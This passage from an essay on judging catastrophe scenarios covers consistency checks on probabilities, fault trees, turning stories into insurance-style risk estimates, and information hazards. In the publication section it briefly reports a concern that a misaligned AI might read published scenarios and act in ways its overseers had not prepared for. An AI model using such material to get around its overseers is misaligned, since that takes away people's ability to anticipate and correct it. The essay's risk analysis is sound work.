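For instance, an expert might give a great-power war (A) a 20 per cent chance this century and a severe engineered pandemic (B) a 10 per cent chance, then say that B would have a 60 per cent chance if A happened. These three figures cannot all be right. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 would contain the war and 120 of those would also contain the pandemic, but the expert's second figure allows only 100 futures with a pandemic in total. Given the first two figures, the chance of B given A can be at most 50 per cent.

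If the expert lowers it to 30 per cent, the numbers fit:

| | Pandemic | No pandemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| No war | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 800 futures without a war contain a pandemic, so the expert's figures imply a 5 per cent chance of B without A, which the expert may not have considered. A pandemic is therefore six times as likely with a war as without one. If the expert thinks that difference is too large, they have to change one of the other figures.

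The expert may have reversed the question and estimated how likely a future with a pandemic is to contain a war. In the table, 60 of the 100 futures with a pandemic also contain a war, so 60 per cent would be a sensible answer to that question.

The same check works on Stephen Clare's estimates for great-power war. He gives a 35 per cent chance of a serious conflict, and puts the chance that powerful new weapons are deployed at 30 to 70 per cent with a war and 5 to 30 per cent without one. Together, these figures imply an overall chance of deployment between 14 and 44 per cent. Someone who thinks the overall chance is 60 per cent must disagree with at least one of his figures, and can use this breakdown to identify which.

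The Stanford study used the same basic rule for every combination of disasters. A cross-impact table would have improved it by requiring the planners to defend a separate figure for each pair. However, the number of conditional estimates grows quickly, from 12 for four events to 90 for ten. The method also can't show which of two contradictory answers is wrong, and experts can give consistent numbers that are far from the truth.

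### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The analyst puts the disaster at the top of a diagram and works backwards to its causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur, and an "or" gate joins causes any one of which is enough. A single diagram can therefore show both the critic's list of required steps and the defender's alternative routes.

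Suppose the scenario with five independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance, has a second, independent way to achieve the third step, also with a 70 per cent chance. The chance of that step rises to 91 per cent, and the chance of the whole scenario rises from 17 to 22 per cent. A second way to achieve every step would raise it to about 62 per cent. The many-routes reply is therefore strongest when there are alternatives for every step that could fail.

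Fault trees can greatly understate risk when failures that look independent share a cause. If two safety systems each fail once in 1,000 cases, an "and" gate gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail. If a fire has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying both, the true risk is about a hundred times higher. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged cables for several safety systems at once. In a joint scenario, a great-power war could likewise cause several failures at once.

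Engineers can estimate many of the probabilities in a reactor's fault tree from the records of valves and pumps, but nobody has comparable records for treaties between nuclear powers or for systems that monitor superhuman AI. So a fault tree of a joint catastrophe is more useful for finding a weakness that appears in every branch than for calculating the probability of the catastrophe.

### Joining stories to estimates

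In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a regular procedure for turning stories about AI catastrophes into risk estimates. One team writes a detailed narrative, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost. An agency then combines these estimates with data on real events, publishes the results, and commissions another story.

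The narratives are meant to avoid the assumption that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. In this model, catastrophes are either observed, imagined, or known only to God, and each new narrative moves one from the "known only to God" group to the "imagined" group. The narratives should also include a point at which someone could have acted differently, so that readers can look for ways to prevent the disaster.

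In the model, the expected loss from an event is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. A hypothetical event that happens once in 200 years and costs $100 billion therefore adds $500 million to the expected yearly loss. If an analyst has only a 20 per cent chance of thinking of the event unaided, they will underestimate the yearly loss by $400 million on average.

This shows the value of imagination only if the underwriters' estimates are roughly right. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors, which cancel out on average, but the conjunction fallacy pushes estimates in one direction. The team asks for "thick" narratives, full of causes and consequences, and a plausible cause raised the estimates of the forecasters in Istanbul.

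They propose keeping the writers apart from the underwriters, who can then treat an alarming story sceptically. That would at least stop writers from judging their own scenarios. But the Istanbul forecasters were misled by the story about Poland even though they hadn't written it. A better safeguard would be to give one group of underwriters the full narrative and another only its ending. If the first group gave a higher probability, the agency would know that the detail had swayed them.

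Part of the proposal already exists. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme sends insurers a detailed description of an imaginary attack and asks them to estimate their losses. Because the exercise mainly collects loss estimates, it offers little evidence that underwriters can estimate the probability of something unprecedented. Carpenter and colleagues present a mathematical model of the full cycle but report no trial of it. They say the best way to find out whether the idea is useless is to try it.

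A trial should begin with single-cause scenarios, because the basic model assumes that catastrophes occur independently. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge one disaster can set off others and say the model could be changed to include this. Making that change would be most of the work of testing a joint scenario. Insurance losses are also a poor measure of extinction, because there would be no survivors to make claims.

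### What nobody can check

Waiting won't settle the probability of a joint catastrophe. If one planner gives a scenario a 17 per cent chance this century and another gives it 1 per cent, a century without the catastrophe is only about 1.2 times as likely on the second estimate as on the first. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it might leave few survivors to use that evidence.

Some of the steps can be tested sooner. Researchers can repeat the laboratory trial with newer AI models, compare the dated forecasts in *AI 2027* with events, and check how much past wars worsened epidemics. A planner should say in advance which result would count against the scenario. Otherwise, it is hard to answer Nordmann's complaint that a sentence can begin with a possibility and end by treating it as a certainty.

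Testing cannot answer other questions, such as how much two global disasters would worsen each other or what a far more intelligent AI would choose to do. Scenarios nobody has imagined cannot be tested either. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through many imagined disasters may become overconfident and underestimate those they have not imagined.

### Should planners publish the details?

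If a scenario is detailed enough to test, someone may also be able to misuse it. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, meaning a risk that true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Even a general warning can draw attention to a weapon. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had noticed the power of biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

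Carpenter and colleagues recognise that malicious people could learn from their narratives, and that a misaligned AI might read them and choose a course of action its overseers had not prepared for. They therefore think some speculation should stay private, although their standard procedure is to publish the narrative after every round.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't correct a scenario they haven't seen, and officials may spend money on a danger that any competent critic would have dismissed. Keeping a scenario private also leaves the people who could prevent it without a warning.

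Critics and attackers mostly need different information. To judge whether AI makes a pathogen attack more likely, a critic needs to know which abilities the scenario assumes, how the steps depend on one another and where the probabilities come from. The critic does not need a recipe, a supplier or a target. Planners can therefore publish the assumptions and reasoning, and show the operational details only to a few reviewers, if anyone needs them. This is harder when the combination itself is the dangerous idea, because even a one-sentence summary would reveal it.

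### A checklist for readers

1. What probability would you give the ending if you had never read the story?
2. Would the catastrophe still happen without one of the technologies?
3. Does the estimate for each step assume that the earlier steps have happened?
4. Could one event, such as a war, make several steps more likely or several defences fail?
5. Do all the figures fit into one table of 1,000 futures?
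6. If the planner relies on other routes to the same ending, what do those routes have in common?
7. Which step could researchers test in the next few years, and what result would make the planner drop the scenario?
8. Where could someone break the chain, and would the actor have another way to continue?
9. Has the planner published any detail that would help an attacker more than a critic?
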